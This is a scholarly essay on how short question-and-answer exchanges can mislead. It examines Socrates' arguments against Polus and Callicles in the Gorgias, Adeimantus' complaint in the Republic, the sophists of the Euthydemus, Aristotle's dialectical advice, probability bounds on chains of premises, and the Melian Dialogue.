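Roberts notes in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias* that the inference to the fourth line looks valid, since if one of two possibilities must hold and one does not, the other does. But the second premise does not specify for whom the shameful thing is painful or harmful. When Socrates introduced the idea, the people who felt pleasure were those looking at a beautiful body. In the third premise, he asks only about the pain of the wrongdoer and the victim.

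In a 1967 article that began the modern dispute, Gregory Vlastos argued that Socrates should have asked whether doing or suffering injustice is more painful for people who observe or think about it. If a guardian cheats an orphan out of his inheritance, the orphan suffers and the guardian does not. But neighbours who hear of it may find the guardian's conduct more painful to think about than the orphan's loss. That pain would be enough to make cheating the more shameful of the two, so it would not follow that cheating is also more harmful. Socrates also leaves open who is harmed. Cheating harms the orphan, and it harms a city where people can no longer trust guardians, but Polus could grant all this and still prefer to be the guardian. Socrates needs to show that cheating harms the guardian himself, and he never asks Polus about that.

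According to Roberts, Vlastos thought that Plato might not have noticed the fallacy, and many scholars have replied that the argument is valid once its ambiguities are cleared up. They have some support in the text, since Plato mentions spectators only in connection with bodies, and Polus accepts the general principle without any such qualification. If the second premise concerns only the pain and harm that fall on the wrongdoer and the victim, the conclusion follows, but then Polus has no reason to accept the premise. The pleasure that music gives its hearers is no reason to think that a shameful act must hurt or harm the person who does it. Polus had just refused almost the same claim, so he would probably have refused the premise if Socrates had put it this plainly.

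*The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) offers a different defense, that the argument is incomplete rather than fallacious. It holds that one of the main premises needs more support, which Socrates supplies later, in his conversation with Callicles and in the myth that closes the dialogue. That support may help someone who reads to the end, but Polus agreed before hearing any of it.

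Polus does object a little later. Socrates says that injustice is the most shameful of evils, so it must be the most painful or the most harmful. He asks whether it is more painful than poverty and sickness, and Polus says that this does not seem to follow (477d). The objection is sensible, but it helps Socrates. Polus has already granted that injustice must exceed the other evils in either pain or harm, so denying that it is more painful commits him to saying that it is more harmful, and therefore the greatest evil. He needed to object earlier, when he was agreeing about beautiful bodies and nothing seemed to depend on his answers.

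Socrates announces that he has proved his claim. But as Roberts points out, the argument is an elenchus, so Polus could drop any of the first three premises instead. Polus drops none of them, but he does not seem to accept the conclusion either. Socrates then infers that a man who has done wrong should use rhetoric to accuse himself, so that a judge can cure him by punishment. Polus says this seems very strange to him, though it probably agrees with the premises (480e).

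### Callicles' charge of shame

Callicles asks whether Socrates is joking, because if he is right, people are living their whole lives upside down (481b–c). He says that Gorgias and Polus both conceded too much out of shame. In his account, Gorgias said he would teach justice because people would have been displeased if he had said no, and Polus laughed at this but then made the same mistake by granting that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it (482c–e). *The Sound of Silence*, an article on the dialogue, also holds that this concession secured Polus' defeat. But Polus expressly denied at the time that the more shameful thing is the worse one, and he lost only after he also accepted the account of beauty.

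Callicles accuses Socrates more precisely of exploiting an ambiguity in "shameful". He holds that some things are shameful by nature, and others only by convention, because the weak majority have agreed to condemn them. He says Polus meant that doing wrong is more shameful by convention, but Socrates went on as if Polus had meant by nature (482e–483a). Roberts shows that this would ruin the argument, because if the first premise is about convention and the second about nature, the two do not connect and the fourth line no longer follows. De Sena (2022), in *What Plato Shows that Callicles Infers in the Gorgias*, thinks Callicles has plausible reasons for accusing Socrates of playing tricks with these words.

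Roberts nevertheless agrees with another scholar, James Doyle, that Callicles reads too much into what Polus said, since Polus never hints at any such distinction. It is also doubtful that Polus spoke out of shame, since he was not too embarrassed to tell a roomful of people that they would all like to be Archelaus. He may have said that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it because, like most people, he thought so.

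Socrates, however, accepts the charge. He says Gorgias and Polus were so modest that they contradicted themselves in front of a large company on the most important matters (487a–b). Later he says he scared them and made them too modest to say what they thought (494d). He tells Callicles that testing another person's soul takes knowledge, goodwill and frankness, and that Callicles has all three, so anything the two of them agree on will need no further test (487a–e).

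Knowledge, goodwill and frankness are a good start on a list of what makes agreement worth having. Someone without knowledge may miss a mistake, someone without goodwill may let it pass, and someone without frankness may see it and keep quiet. But two people with all three qualities can still share an error, so Socrates promises too much when he says that their agreement would be the truth. The list also undermines his earlier claim that Polus's assent alone was enough for him (475e–476a), because if Polus spoke out of shame, Socrates did not have the one witness he needed.

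An answer given out of shame may still be sincere. A man who is ashamed to say "I would cheat an orphan" may think it wrong, in which case the question has brought out a belief that his theory had hidden. Or he may only be afraid of what his listeners will think. He gives the same answer in both cases, so the questioner cannot tell from it why he is ashamed.

### Callicles stops answering

Callicles says that the best life is one of large desires and the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether a man with an itch who could scratch it all his life would be happy, then gives a more disreputable example, which disgusts Callicles. When Socrates asks whether pleasure and the good are the same, Callicles says that they are, "for the sake of consistency" (495a). Socrates protests that Callicles is breaking their agreement if he says what he does not believe, and Callicles assures him that he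 is serious.

Socrates then gives two arguments against Callicles. First, when a thirsty man drinks, his pain and his pleasure stop together, but good and bad do not stop together, so pleasure cannot be the same as the good (496c–497d). Second, cowards are at least as pleased as brave men when the enemy retreats, so if pleasure made people good, cowards would be at least as good as the brave (498a–499b). Callicles replies that he granted the point as a joke, and that everyone knows some pleasures are better than others. Either he was insincere when he said he was serious, or he is now hiding a change of position. Socrates complains of being deceived, but he cannot find out which is true and has to accept what Callicles gives him (499b–c).

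After this Callicles agrees to things to finish sooner and to oblige Gorgias (501c). He eventually says that he is paying no attention and has answered only to be polite to Gorgias (505c). Gorgias had earlier urged him to keep answering because the company wanted to hear the argument out (497b). So the audience's enjoyment, which had helped keep Gorgias in the discussion, also kept Callicles in it. An answer given out of boredom or politeness is less useful than one given out of shame, because it reveals nothing about what the answerer thinks of the claim. It is also worse than silence, because Socrates then treats it as an agreed step.

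Callicles suggests that Socrates finish alone, either by speaking continuously or by answering his own questions. Socrates does not want to leave the argument unfinished, so he takes both parts (505c–507a). He asks whether the pleasant is the same as the good, replies that it is not, and adds that he and Callicles have agreed on that. He asks whether an orderly soul is better than a disorderly one, and replies "Certainly". This is a long speech in the form of questions and answers. To make up for the missing answerer, Socrates says that he speaks without knowledge, asks everyone present to interrupt if he goes wrong, and promises to honour Callicles as his greatest benefactor for refuting him. Nobody interrupts, and Callicles tells him to continue.

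Socrates soon says that his conclusions are fastened with "iron and steel", although he adds that he does not know how these things are, only that he has never met anyone who could deny them without looking ridiculous (508e–509a). His conclusions are less secure than he suggests, because they depend heavily on the claim that order makes a soul good, as it does a house or a ship. When Socrates was leading up to that claim, Callicles had said "Let it be as you say" (504a).

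### "Not quite convinced"

Callicles does start answering again. Schofield (2023), in *Callicles' Return*, regards the pages that follow (509–522) as the dialogue's most sustained debate between rival answers to its central question. Callicles sometimes answers sincerely, as when he finds it infuriating that a bad man can kill a good one (511b). At other times he agrees as a favour, and says so (516b). When Socrates concludes that Pericles was not a good statesman, Callicles replies that this follows on Socrates' view. Socrates answers that it is Callicles' own view, given what he has admitted (516d). Socrates is right by the rules of the discussion, but granting claims as a favour does not make Callicles believe what follows from them.

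In the middle of this debate, Callicles says that Socrates' words always seem good to him but that, like most people, he is not quite convinced (513c). Socrates blames Callicles' love for the Athenian people and thinks he may be convinced if they go over the same matters more thoroughly. Kaiser (2017) observes in *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?* ("Overcome in argument, but not convinced?") that scholars often read the dialogue as the story of Socrates' failure to convince Callicles.

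Callicles can also be read more charitably. A person can find each step of an argument acceptable and still be surer that the conclusion is false than that every step is true. He then has good reason to think the argument contains a mistake, even if he cannot find it. Callicles may be reasoning like this, or he may be refusing to consider an argument that threatens his career. An onlooker could not easily tell which, and perhaps Callicles could not either.

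By the standard he set for Polus, Socrates achieved nothing worth mentioning, because he did not make Callicles his witness. The result is also mildly reassuring about the risk of steering, since Socrates was a very skilled questioner and got nearly all the answers he wanted, yet Callicles kept his own opinion. The listeners were less well protected, because they heard Callicles agree dozens of times and might reasonably have taken this as evidence that Socrates was right.

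### Socrates' own long speeches

Socrates asks others to be brief, but he speaks at great length himself. His first long speech compares rhetoric to cookery, which pleases the body without caring about its health and would easily beat medicine before a jury of children (464b–465d). He then apologises to Polus for the length, explaining that Polus did not understand him when he spoke briefly. He adds that Polus may speak at equal length if Socrates fails to understand one of his answers (465e–466a). The excuse is fair, because even Gorgias had said that he could not follow the short version, which called rhetoric the "ghost or counterfeit of a part of politics" (463d–e).

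Socrates has a poorer excuse for a later speech, in which he argues that the great Athenian statesmen filled the city with docks and walls with no regard for justice. He tells Callicles that he has to speak like a mob-orator because Callicles will not answer (519d). But Callicles had been answering until the speech began, and had just made an objection (517a–b). Socrates then talked for two pages without asking him for a reply.

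Irani thinks that Socrates accepts long speeches when they help people to understand, and points out that the distinction between belief and teaching does not limit teaching to question and answer. Socrates even praises Callicles' very long speech. Irani's best evidence is the story Socrates tells about two men with jars (493d–494a). One man has sound jars and can rest once he has filled them, while the other has leaky jars and must keep filling them day and night. Several pages of questions had failed to bring out what Callicles thought a good life was, but he explains it as soon as he hears the story, replying that the man with full jars lives like a stone and that a pleasant life depends on having as much as possible flow in.

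So Irani is right that a long speech can succeed where short questions have failed. But Socrates tells the story in two versions, and after each he stops to ask Callicles whether he is persuaded. Callicles says no both times, and the second time he explains why. He could reject the story as freely as he could a short question.

Socrates ends with a myth (523a–527e), told in what Irani identifies as the longest unbroken speech in the dialogue. Long ago, he says, living judges tried living people on the day they were due to die. They often judged badly, because handsome bodies, wealth and crowds of friendly witnesses impressed them. Zeus therefore ordered that judges and judged should both be dead and naked, so that one soul could look directly at another. The story repeats Socrates' complaint about witnesses in court. Callicles has agreed to listen because it will finish the discussion (523a).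 Socrates tells Callicles that he, Polus and Gorgias, whom he calls the three wisest Greeks of their day, cannot show that people should live in any way other than the one he recommends (527a–b). He has not asked Gorgias or Polus a question for more than forty pages and does not ask them one now, and the dialogue ends before anyone can reply.

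## The complaint that small concessions mislead: Adeimantus, the Euthydemus and Aristotle

Callicles says he is not quite convinced, but he cannot say what is wrong with the argument. In Plato's *Republic*, a friendlier listener, Plato's brother Adeimantus, explains how people can lose an argument at every step and still keep their opinion. He blames the method of short questions and answers itself.

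Socrates has been trying to show that philosophers should rule cities, and has asked Adeimantus's brother Glaucon a series of questions about the philosopher's character (485–487a). Glaucon agrees that when desires run strongly towards one thing they weaken for others, like a stream diverted into a new channel, so a lover of learning will care little for bodily pleasures or money. He agrees that a mind that contemplates all time and all existence will not think human life a great matter, so such a man will not fear death. He also agrees that a man who is orderly and brave, and neither greedy nor boastful, could never be unjust.

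Each of these answers is slightly too generous. A strong desire often weakens others, but some people love both geometry and wine. A man who doesn't care about money has one less motive to cheat, but he may still break his promises because he is too absorbed in his studies to remember them. No single step is outrageous, but by the end Glaucon has agreed that philosophers have nearly every virtue.

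Adeimantus now interrupts (487b–d). He admits that nobody could contradict Socrates, but says that his listeners have little practice at asking and answering, so they think each question leads them a little astray. In Jowett's translation, "these littles accumulate" until the listeners find their first opinions overturned. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert pens in until they cannot move. The listeners have nothing left to say, but they do not think this affects the truth. When they look at actual philosophers, they see that most who stay in philosophy too long become cranks, if not rascals, and even the best become useless to their cities.

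Adeimantus does not accuse Socrates of dishonesty or name a false premise. His complaint would apply equally to an honest questioner who had made a mistake, since an error in a short step can seem too small to object to. In draughts, the weaker player makes only legal moves, which may look sensible at the time, but he loses because the expert sees further ahead.

Adeimantus's complaint also cannot be put down to wounded pride. Blundell and Blondell (1992), in *Character and Method in Plato's Republic*, argue that Plato tends to blame the answerers, or their circumstances, when a discussion fails. Their main example is Thrasymachus, a sophist who defends injustice in the first book of the *Republic*. He blushes and sweats when he sees that he is losing, then cooperates only on the surface and keeps the convictions he could not defend. They describe Adeimantus, by contrast, as attentive and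 persevering, and as already believing that justice is better than injustice.

Socrates says that the critics are right about philosophers and explains why with a comparison (488a–489c), but he does not defend his method. The master of a ship is big and strong, but a little deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless star-gazer. He is useless to them only because they will not use him. Socrates adds that gifted people turn out worse than others when they are badly educated. When he restates the objection at 490d, he mentions what people see when they look at philosophers, but leaves out the draughts players.

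This is still a sensible way to answer someone who remains unconvinced. The listeners doubted the conclusion because of what they had seen of philosophers, and Socrates offers another explanation for it instead of insisting that they had lost the argument. But his explanation doesn't help them tell whether his questions misled them.

### Answers without qualifications

In Plato's *Euthydemus* (Lamb's translation, 1924), the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, who claim they can teach virtue, mislead people on purpose. They question Socrates and a boy called Cleinias in front of a crowd of admirers, and they are much better than either at this kind of contest.

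Euthydemus asks Cleinias whether the people who learn are the wise or the foolish. Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that "whichever way the lad answers, he will be confuted" (275e). Cleinias says that the wise learn. Euthydemus replies that Cleinias did not yet know the things he was learning, so he was foolish while he learned them. Before the boy can recover, Dionysodorus asks which pupils learn a piece that the schoolmaster dictates, and Cleinias has to say that the wise ones do. Socrates then explains to him that "learn" has two senses. It can mean gaining new knowledge, or using knowledge one already has to take something in, which people more often call understanding (277e–278a). Socrates compares the trick to pulling away a stool from someone who is about to sit down.

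Cleinias could have escaped by asking which sense Euthydemus meant. When Socrates tries this later, Euthydemus forbids it. He has offered to prove that Socrates always knows everything, and he begins by asking whether Socrates knows with that by which he has knowledge. Socrates says yes, and asks whether he means the soul. Euthydemus tells him that he should be ashamed to ask a question when he is the one answering (295b). Socrates asks whether he must answer even if he has misunderstood the question, and Euthydemus says that he would be quite content with that. Socrates resists a little longer, then gives in, and the argument goes as follows (295e–296d):

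1. Do you know what you know by means of something? Yes, by my soul. Euthydemus complains that he did not ask what the means was, and Socrates answers simply that there is one.
2. Is it always the same means? Always, whenever I know. Euthydemus tells him to stop adding qualifications, and Socrates withdraws "whenever I know".
3. Do you know everything by this means? Everything that I know. Euthydemus complains again, and Socrates offers to withdraw "that I know".
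4. Could you know all things if you did not know everything? That would be most surprising.
5. Then you always know, and you know everything, so you knew it all before you were born and before heaven and earth existed.

The second question was about the means. Socrates meant that whenever he knows something, he knows it with his soul, just as a man who always eats with his right hand is not always eating. Without the qualification, "I always know by this means" can also mean that he knows at all times. "Everything" shifts in the same way, from everything Socrates knows to everything there is. The fourth question is a truism and gives no reason to think that Socrates knows all things. Each of the two phrases that Euthydemus objects to is three words long in Lamb's English, and the proof fails if Socrates keeps either one.

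So Socrates could defend himself without a long speech, as long as he was free to say what he meant. Protagoras needed the same freedom to correct Socrates about courage and confidence.

Socrates escapes the argument by asking where, if he knows everything, he learned that good men are unjust. Dionysodorus says "Nowhere", Socrates concludes that there is something he does not know, and Euthydemus scolds his brother for spoiling the argument (296e–297a). Earlier, Ctesippus, an admirer of Cleinias, had asked each of the brothers, who also claimed to know everything, how many teeth the other had, so that the company could check by counting, but they refused (294c). Like the listeners Adeimantus describes, Ctesippus wanted to compare the conclusion with something he could see.

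The brothers do not keep to their own rule either. When Ctesippus asks whether all things are silent or all things speak, Dionysodorus answers "Neither and both" (300d), and Ctesippus laughs and declares him beaten. Ctesippus has picked up the brothers' art by listening to them, and Socrates teases them by saying that anyone else could learn it as quickly (303e–304a).

In the *Euthydemus*, the crowd applauds wildly, but nobody seems to come away believing the conclusions. One conclusion is that Ctesippus' dog is his father, because the dog is a father and is his (298d–e). People who hear this know there is a mistake before they find it. If they had no independent way to judge the conclusion, nothing would warn them to look for a mistake.

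### Aristotle's advice to questioners

Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote instructions for debates in which an answerer defends a claim and a questioner tries to make him contradict it. In the eighth book of the *Topics*, he tells questioners how to hide where their questions lead, because an answerer who sees the conclusion coming may refuse to grant something true and familiar. Someone investigating alone has no need to do this and may even prefer premises that are clearly close to the conclusion. Aristotle says that concealment serves only the contest, but that questioners have to use it because they are always arguing against somebody.

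Suppose a questioner wants to follow this advice with the father who thinks that a good teacher is one whose pupils always enjoy the lessons. He would start with a subject far from teaching and ask for a broader claim than he needs, such as that people who look after others must sometimes displease them. He would mix in questions about, say, school fees, to separate the answers that belong together. He would present the important question as just an illustration, or say that most people agree with the point, because an answerer does not like to go against common opinion without a definite objection. He would sometimes object to his own argument, since people are less guarded with someone who seems impartial. He would leave the intermediate conclusions unstated and usually save the question he cared about most for last, because people tend to refuse what an opponent asks first.

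Aristotle says that if the questioner does this well, people will hear the conclusion and still ask "Well, but why is that?" This is odd, because the method is supposed to let the answerer follow every step. He also suggests padding the argument with things it does not need, as people do when they draw false geometrical figures, because a mass of detail hides the fallacy.

Some concealment has a better justification. Aristotle observes that people are more willing to say what they think when they cannot tell which answer the questioner wants. If the father sees that "yes" will lose him the argument, he has a reason to say "no" whatever he believes. Hiding the conclusion removes that reason, but it also keeps him from thinking harder about the answers that matter most.

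Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, an appendix to the *Topics*, deals with arguments that only appear to refute. Its fifteenth chapter lists devices a questioner can use. He can argue at length, because it is hard to keep many things in view at once, or speak quickly, because people who fall behind look ahead less. He can make the answerer angry by being openly unfair, since agitated people are less careful. He can alternate between two lines of argument, even ones that lead to opposite conclusions, so that the answerer has to guard against both. He can make a claim look reasonable by putting an extreme one beside it, as in "Should a man obey his parents in everything, or disobey them in everything?"

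Two more of these devices depend on people not remembering exactly what the answerer has said. After the answerer has granted several examples, the questioner may treat the general rule as agreed without ever asking about it. The answerer sometimes thinks he agreed to it, and the audience, remembering the examples, assumes he did. The questioner may also announce "Therefore so-and-so is not true" when he has not proved it. Aristotle calls this the most sophistical of all the unfair tricks.

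Length helps the questioner here, although Socrates complained to Protagoras that long answers made him forget the subject. Forty short questions can be as hard to remember as a speech, and a rule that keeps each turn brief doesn't limit how many turns there are or how fast they come. In the twelfth chapter, Aristotle's ways to trap an answerer include demanding that he say only what he thinks, which was Socrates' own rule.

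Aristotle disapproves of the unfair argument he describes in these chapters. But he adds that the methods of concealment in the *Topics* are useful for it too, because concealment and deceit both aim to avoid detection. The way a questioner hides the purpose of his questions therefore does not show the answerer whether he is honest.

### Aristotle's advice to answerers

Aristotle says that nobody had handed down rules for answerers who argue for practice or inquiry, so he proposes some. In the fifth chapter of the same book of the *Topics*, he tells the answerer to grant only premises that are more acceptable than the questioner's intended conclusion. Suppose a questioner wants to show that people should keep their promises, and asks the answerer to agree that the gods punish every liar. The answerer should refuse, because most people are surer about promises than about the gods, so the premise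 cannot make the conclusion more convincing.

This rule gives the least protection to people who defend common sense. If an answerer holds what nearly everyone believes, the questioner is arguing for something nearly everyone rejects, and Aristotle tells the answerer to grant even unpopular premises as long as they are less unpopular than that conclusion. Polus was defending the common view, so by this standard he had to grant Socrates' account of beauty unless it was harder to believe than the claim that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. The answerer also compares each premise with the conclusion separately, so the rule doesn't address Adeimantus' worry that small errors accumulate.

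In the sixth chapter of the book, Aristotle advises the answerer on what to say along with a yes or a no. If a question bears on the argument and the answer is generally accepted, the answerer should admit this but point out that the premise is too close to the original claim, which will collapse if he grants it. If the premise is absurd, he should admit that the conclusion would follow from it but refuse to grant it. He then makes his concessions "with his eyes open", and nobody will hold him personally responsible for the result. In the fourth chapter Aristotle similarly describes the answerer's whole task as making the absurdity appear to come from the position and not from him.

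This would have helped the people Socrates questioned, who found it hard to have a claim refuted without feeling disgraced. But an answerer can give such warnings only if he notices that a question matters, and the questioner has learned to hide that. Euthydemus would also have disallowed the warnings because they answer more than he asked.

When a questioner moves from examples to a general rule, Aristotle recommends granting the examples, if they are true, and looking for a counterexample to the rule. The father can agree about doctors and trainers, and then mention a wedding singer, whose work is to please people. Aristotle also tells the answerer to attack his own claim before he has to defend it. This is good advice for a student preparing for a debate, but it is little use to someone Socrates questions without warning.

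The most useful defence is the right to draw distinctions. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle says that questioners insist less often than they used to on a plain yes or no, because their questions are so badly framed that the answerer has to correct them. An ambiguous question is two questions, and he calls giving a single answer to two questions "the death of discussion". He adds that people often notice an ambiguity but let it pass, because objecting every time would make them seem obstructive.

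An answerer who misses the ambiguity may correct his answer at the end. Aristotle's example is whether "speaking of the silent" is possible, a phrase that also appears in the *Euthydemus*. It can mean that a silent person speaks, or that someone speaks about things that are silent. A man who has said no can explain afterwards which he was denying. Aristotle reasonably allows this because traps are hard to foresee during questioning and easier to see at leisure. Even a person who understands a fallacy may recognise it too late. If answerers could never reopen their answers, a questioner would gain by surprising them.

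### How small doubts add up

Adeimantus' listeners thought that each question misled them only slightly. Multiplying the premises' probabilities to see how much this could matter works only if the premises are independent, but probability theory also sets a limit that holds whether or not they are. The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false cannot be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

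Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves this with a matchbox. The box is one unit long, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 have to fit in it lengthwise. Together they measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, then both premises are true with a probability of at least 0.7, and the conclusion is true whenever they both are. The same reasoning extends to any number of premises. If there are *n* of them, and each has a chance of at most *e* of being false, then

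probability of the conclusion ≥ 1 − *ne*.

For premises that are each 95 per cent likely to be true, the limit compares with the independent case as follows:

| Number of premises | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all the premises are true, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

The guarantee can fall to zero. In a hundred equally likely situations, each of the twenty premises could be false in five, with no two false in the same one, so that every situation contains a false premise. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that logic does not rule out this worst case if the conclusion depends on every premise. At the other extreme, all twenty might be false in the same five situations and true in the other ninety-five.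 If the premises are independent, the probability that all are true lies between these extremes, at about 36 per cent. That figure is not the probability of the conclusion, which may be true even if a premise is false.

Adams and Levine also suggest how a long argument can avoid the problem. In their example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say that they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, because one wrong report could make this false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because that does not depend on any particular report. A questioner could similarly reach the same conclusion in several separate ways. In the usual chain of agreed steps, one bad answer can be enough to break the argument.

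So Callicles may have been reasonable to stay unconvinced even if he could not fault any step. Edgington mentions a similar case, an author who believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. An answerer in Callicles' position may reasonably reconsider the answers he trusts least.

By the same arithmetic, this excuse does not work for short arguments. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a conclusion is false, and 95 per cent sure of each premise, is consistent only if the argument has at least eighteen premises. With four premises, about as many as Socrates used against Polus, he has to think that at least one is no more than about 78 per cent likely, and he should try to say which.

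The guarantee also does not cover invalid arguments. If "learn" changes meaning halfway through an argument, every answer may be certainly true and the conclusion still false. The trouble Adeimantus' listeners had could have come from many small doubts or from small shifts of meaning like this one, and his complaint does not distinguish between them. Asking how confident one is in each answer helps with the doubts, but finding a shift of meaning requires comparing the answers with each other.

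### When doubt protects a mistake

Anyone can say that an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, whether or not it does. Suppose a man refuses to believe that his son stole some money. The money was in a chest at noon, it was gone by evening, and nobody but the son opened the chest in between. If the man would have called each of these three facts 95 per cent certain before he saw what they implied, he should think it at least 85 per cent likely that his son took the money. He may instead become less sure of the facts. That is reasonable if he has seen his son turn down many chances to steal, because this is evidence about what happened to the money, but not if he only finds the conclusion unbearable.

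Adeimantus' listeners did have evidence of their own, since they had seen what became of philosophers. Aristotle accepts this kind of reply. In chapter 18 of *On Sophistical Refutations*, he says that one can answer a valid argument with a false conclusion by refuting a premise or by showing that the conclusion is false. But he also warns that someone who criticizes an argument but cannot say where it is weak will seem to be complaining from inexperience.

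The answerer is fairer to the questioner if he says which answer he takes back and what he would say now. The questioner can then defend that step or look for another. If the answerer rejects the conclusion without taking anything back, the questioner has nothing to reply to.

Aristotle teaches answerers ways to avoid ever being in the wrong. If a questioner draws a false or absurd consequence from their claim, they should protest that he is assuming what he set out to prove. On subjects where opinion is divided, they can change their terms without anyone noticing, and Aristotle says "the change will make the position irrefutable". He offers this advice for dealing with unfair questioners, but an answerer could use it just as well against an honest one who was right.

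## The Melian Dialogue: the stronger side asks for short exchanges

Euthydemus could do little more than embarrass a man who answered him badly. In 416 BCE, Athenian envoys proposed short exchanges to the leaders of Melos, a small Aegean island, while an Athenian army waited nearby to besiege the city. The Athenian historian Thucydides reports their conversation, which scholars call the Melian Dialogue, in his history of the war between Athens and Sparta (5.84–116).

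Thucydides composed the words himself. Alker (1980), in *The Dialectical Logic of Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, quotes Thucydides' statement that he made speakers say what he thought each occasion demanded, while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they had really said. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, thinks that a real discussion took place and that the envoys or their generals passed on the gist. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought Thucydides had made up the dialogue for dramatic effect. Either way, the dialogue is weak evidence of how negotiators behave, but better evidence of what an observant man of the time thought short exchanges could do.

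### Keeping the envoys from the people

The Melians were colonists of Sparta. Unlike the other islanders, they had refused to submit to Athens, and they had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Athens and its allies now sent 38 ships and more than 3,400 soldiers. Bosworth estimates the island's whole population at perhaps 3,000.

Before doing any damage, the Athenian generals sent envoys to demand that Melos submit. The small group of men who governed the island made the envoys speak to them instead of to the people. The envoys said the leaders were afraid that an uninterrupted speech would deceive the crowd with attractive arguments that nobody had a chance to refute. In Crawley's translation, which Fordham University hosts, the envoys then suggest "a method more cautious still", in which the leaders would not make a set speech either, but would object to whatever they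 disliked and settle it before going further (5.85).

Socrates made a similar complaint about long speeches, but he usually asked the questions himself. The Athenians instead offered to state their case and let the weaker side interrupt.

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Does the Melian Dialogue Serve as an Emphatic Continuation of Pericles' Imperialist Policy?*, thinks the Melian leaders feared that the Athenians, who were practised public speakers, would easily win over a crowd. Bosworth gives a less flattering reason, that the leaders had a personal interest in staying independent and some of the people would probably have favoured surrender. The closed meeting protected the people from a misleading speech, but it also kept them from hearing an accurate warning and questioning anyone about it.

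### What the Melians may talk about

The Melians reply that they have nothing against "quietly instructing each other", but that the army already on their land does not fit the proposal. They complain that the Athenians have come as judges in their own cause. The version in Perseids' *History of the Peloponnesian War* is more precise. It calls the Athenians "judges of what is to be said here", meaning that they will decide whether any argument against them succeeds. The talks had no umpire of the kind Hippias proposed at Callias' house. The Melians also see that arguing well will not save them, because they will get war if they show that they are in the right and therefore refuse to submit, and slavery if the Athenians persuade them (5.86).

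The Athenians threaten to end the talks unless the Melians discuss only how to save their city, judging by the facts in front of them (5.87). Socrates also threatened to leave when Protagoras would not accept his terms, but Protagoras risked only an awkward end to a social gathering. The Melians say that men in their position naturally try many lines of thought, but they agree at once to go on as the Athenians wish (5.88).

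The Athenians now add a second restriction. They will not claim that they deserve their empire for defeating the Persians, or that Melos has wronged them. In return, they expect the Melians not to plead that they never fought for Sparta or harmed Athens. They say both sides know that justice matters only between equals in power. Otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must" (5.89).

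Bosworth argues that readers often misunderstand the remark about justice. In his view, the Greek means that states settle disputes by justice when both are under equal compulsion, even if one is more powerful. In 421 BCE, Athens and Sparta both badly needed peace, so they could work out terms that each thought fair. Four years earlier, only Sparta had needed it, because the Athenians had trapped some of its soldiers on an island. Athens demanded a great deal of territory, and the Spartan envoys broke off the talks. If Bosworth is right, the Athenians at Melos could forbid a subject and threaten to leave because they did not need an agreement.

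The ban on arguing from justice applies to both sides but seriously weakens only the Melians' case. They lose their best argument, that they have done nothing to deserve an attack, while the Athenians lose two pretexts, which they admit nobody would believe. One short question about justice would have helped the Melians more than an hour's speech that had to leave justice out, because the question would at least have made the Athenians say what wrong Melos had done.

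### Justice restated as interest

The Melians try to bring justice back into the discussion by arguing that it is useful to Athens. They say that everyone benefits if people in danger may appeal to what is fair, and may even get by with "arguments not strictly valid". They warn that Athens has as much interest in this as anyone, since if it ever falls, others will take a terrible revenge on it (5.90). The Athenians reply that a rival power such as Sparta is less terrible to those it defeats than subjects who overthrow their rulers, and that they are content to take the risk (5.91). The Melians can do little with this reply, because they are in no position to correct the Athenians about how much risk Athens is willing to run. They could have disputed a charge that they had wronged Athens, because they knew what they had done.

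The Melians next ask how serving could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens. The Athenians answer that the Melians would avoid the worst, and that Athens would gain by not destroying them (5.92–93). The first claim is true, but only because the Athenians themselves would inflict the worst. The Melians then ask to remain neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenians refuse, because their subjects would take friendship with an independent island as a sign of Athenian weakness, and its hatred as proof of power (5.94–95).

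Alker analyses these exchanges with rules for formal disputation that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published in 1977. A proponent asserts a thesis, and a challenger may doubt it without defending a thesis of his own. The challenger may also draw a distinction, which Rescher considers the most creative move in a disputation. The Melians do this when they ask for neutrality, granting that Athens may have an interest in its empire but suggesting that this interest may be compatible with a neutral Melos. The Athenians let the Melians draw this distinction before giving a reason for rejecting it, whereas Euthydemus would not let Socrates add even three words to an answer.

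Alker casts the Athenians as the proponents. This would normally be a disadvantage, because a proponent in an exercise loses if he fails to prove his case. But the Athenians could start the siege even if they failed to prove theirs.

The Melians make their strongest argument a little later. They say that, since they may not talk about justice, they will try to show that their interest is the same as Athens'. If the Athenians attack a neutral city, every other neutral will expect to be next, so Athens will turn states that had no quarrel with it into enemies (5.98). The Melians have turned the complaint that it is wrong to attack a neutral into a prediction of how other neutrals will react. The Athenians answer that the mainland states feel free and will be slow to take precautions, so they are more afraid of independent islanders and resentful subjects, who are more likely to do something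 rash (5.99). This may be correct, but the Melians can't check it during the meeting, and the Athenians presumably know far more than the Melians do about the mood of other cities.

### Sparta and the last speech

From this point the two sides largely exchange roles, with the Melians giving their reasons for hope and the Athenians challenging them. The Melians trust that the gods will favour them, as just men fighting unjust ones, and that the Spartans will help their own colonists out of shame (5.104). The Athenians do not enforce their ban here, but reply that both gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Spartans, more plainly than anyone else, consider whatever they like honourable and whatever suits them just (5.105).

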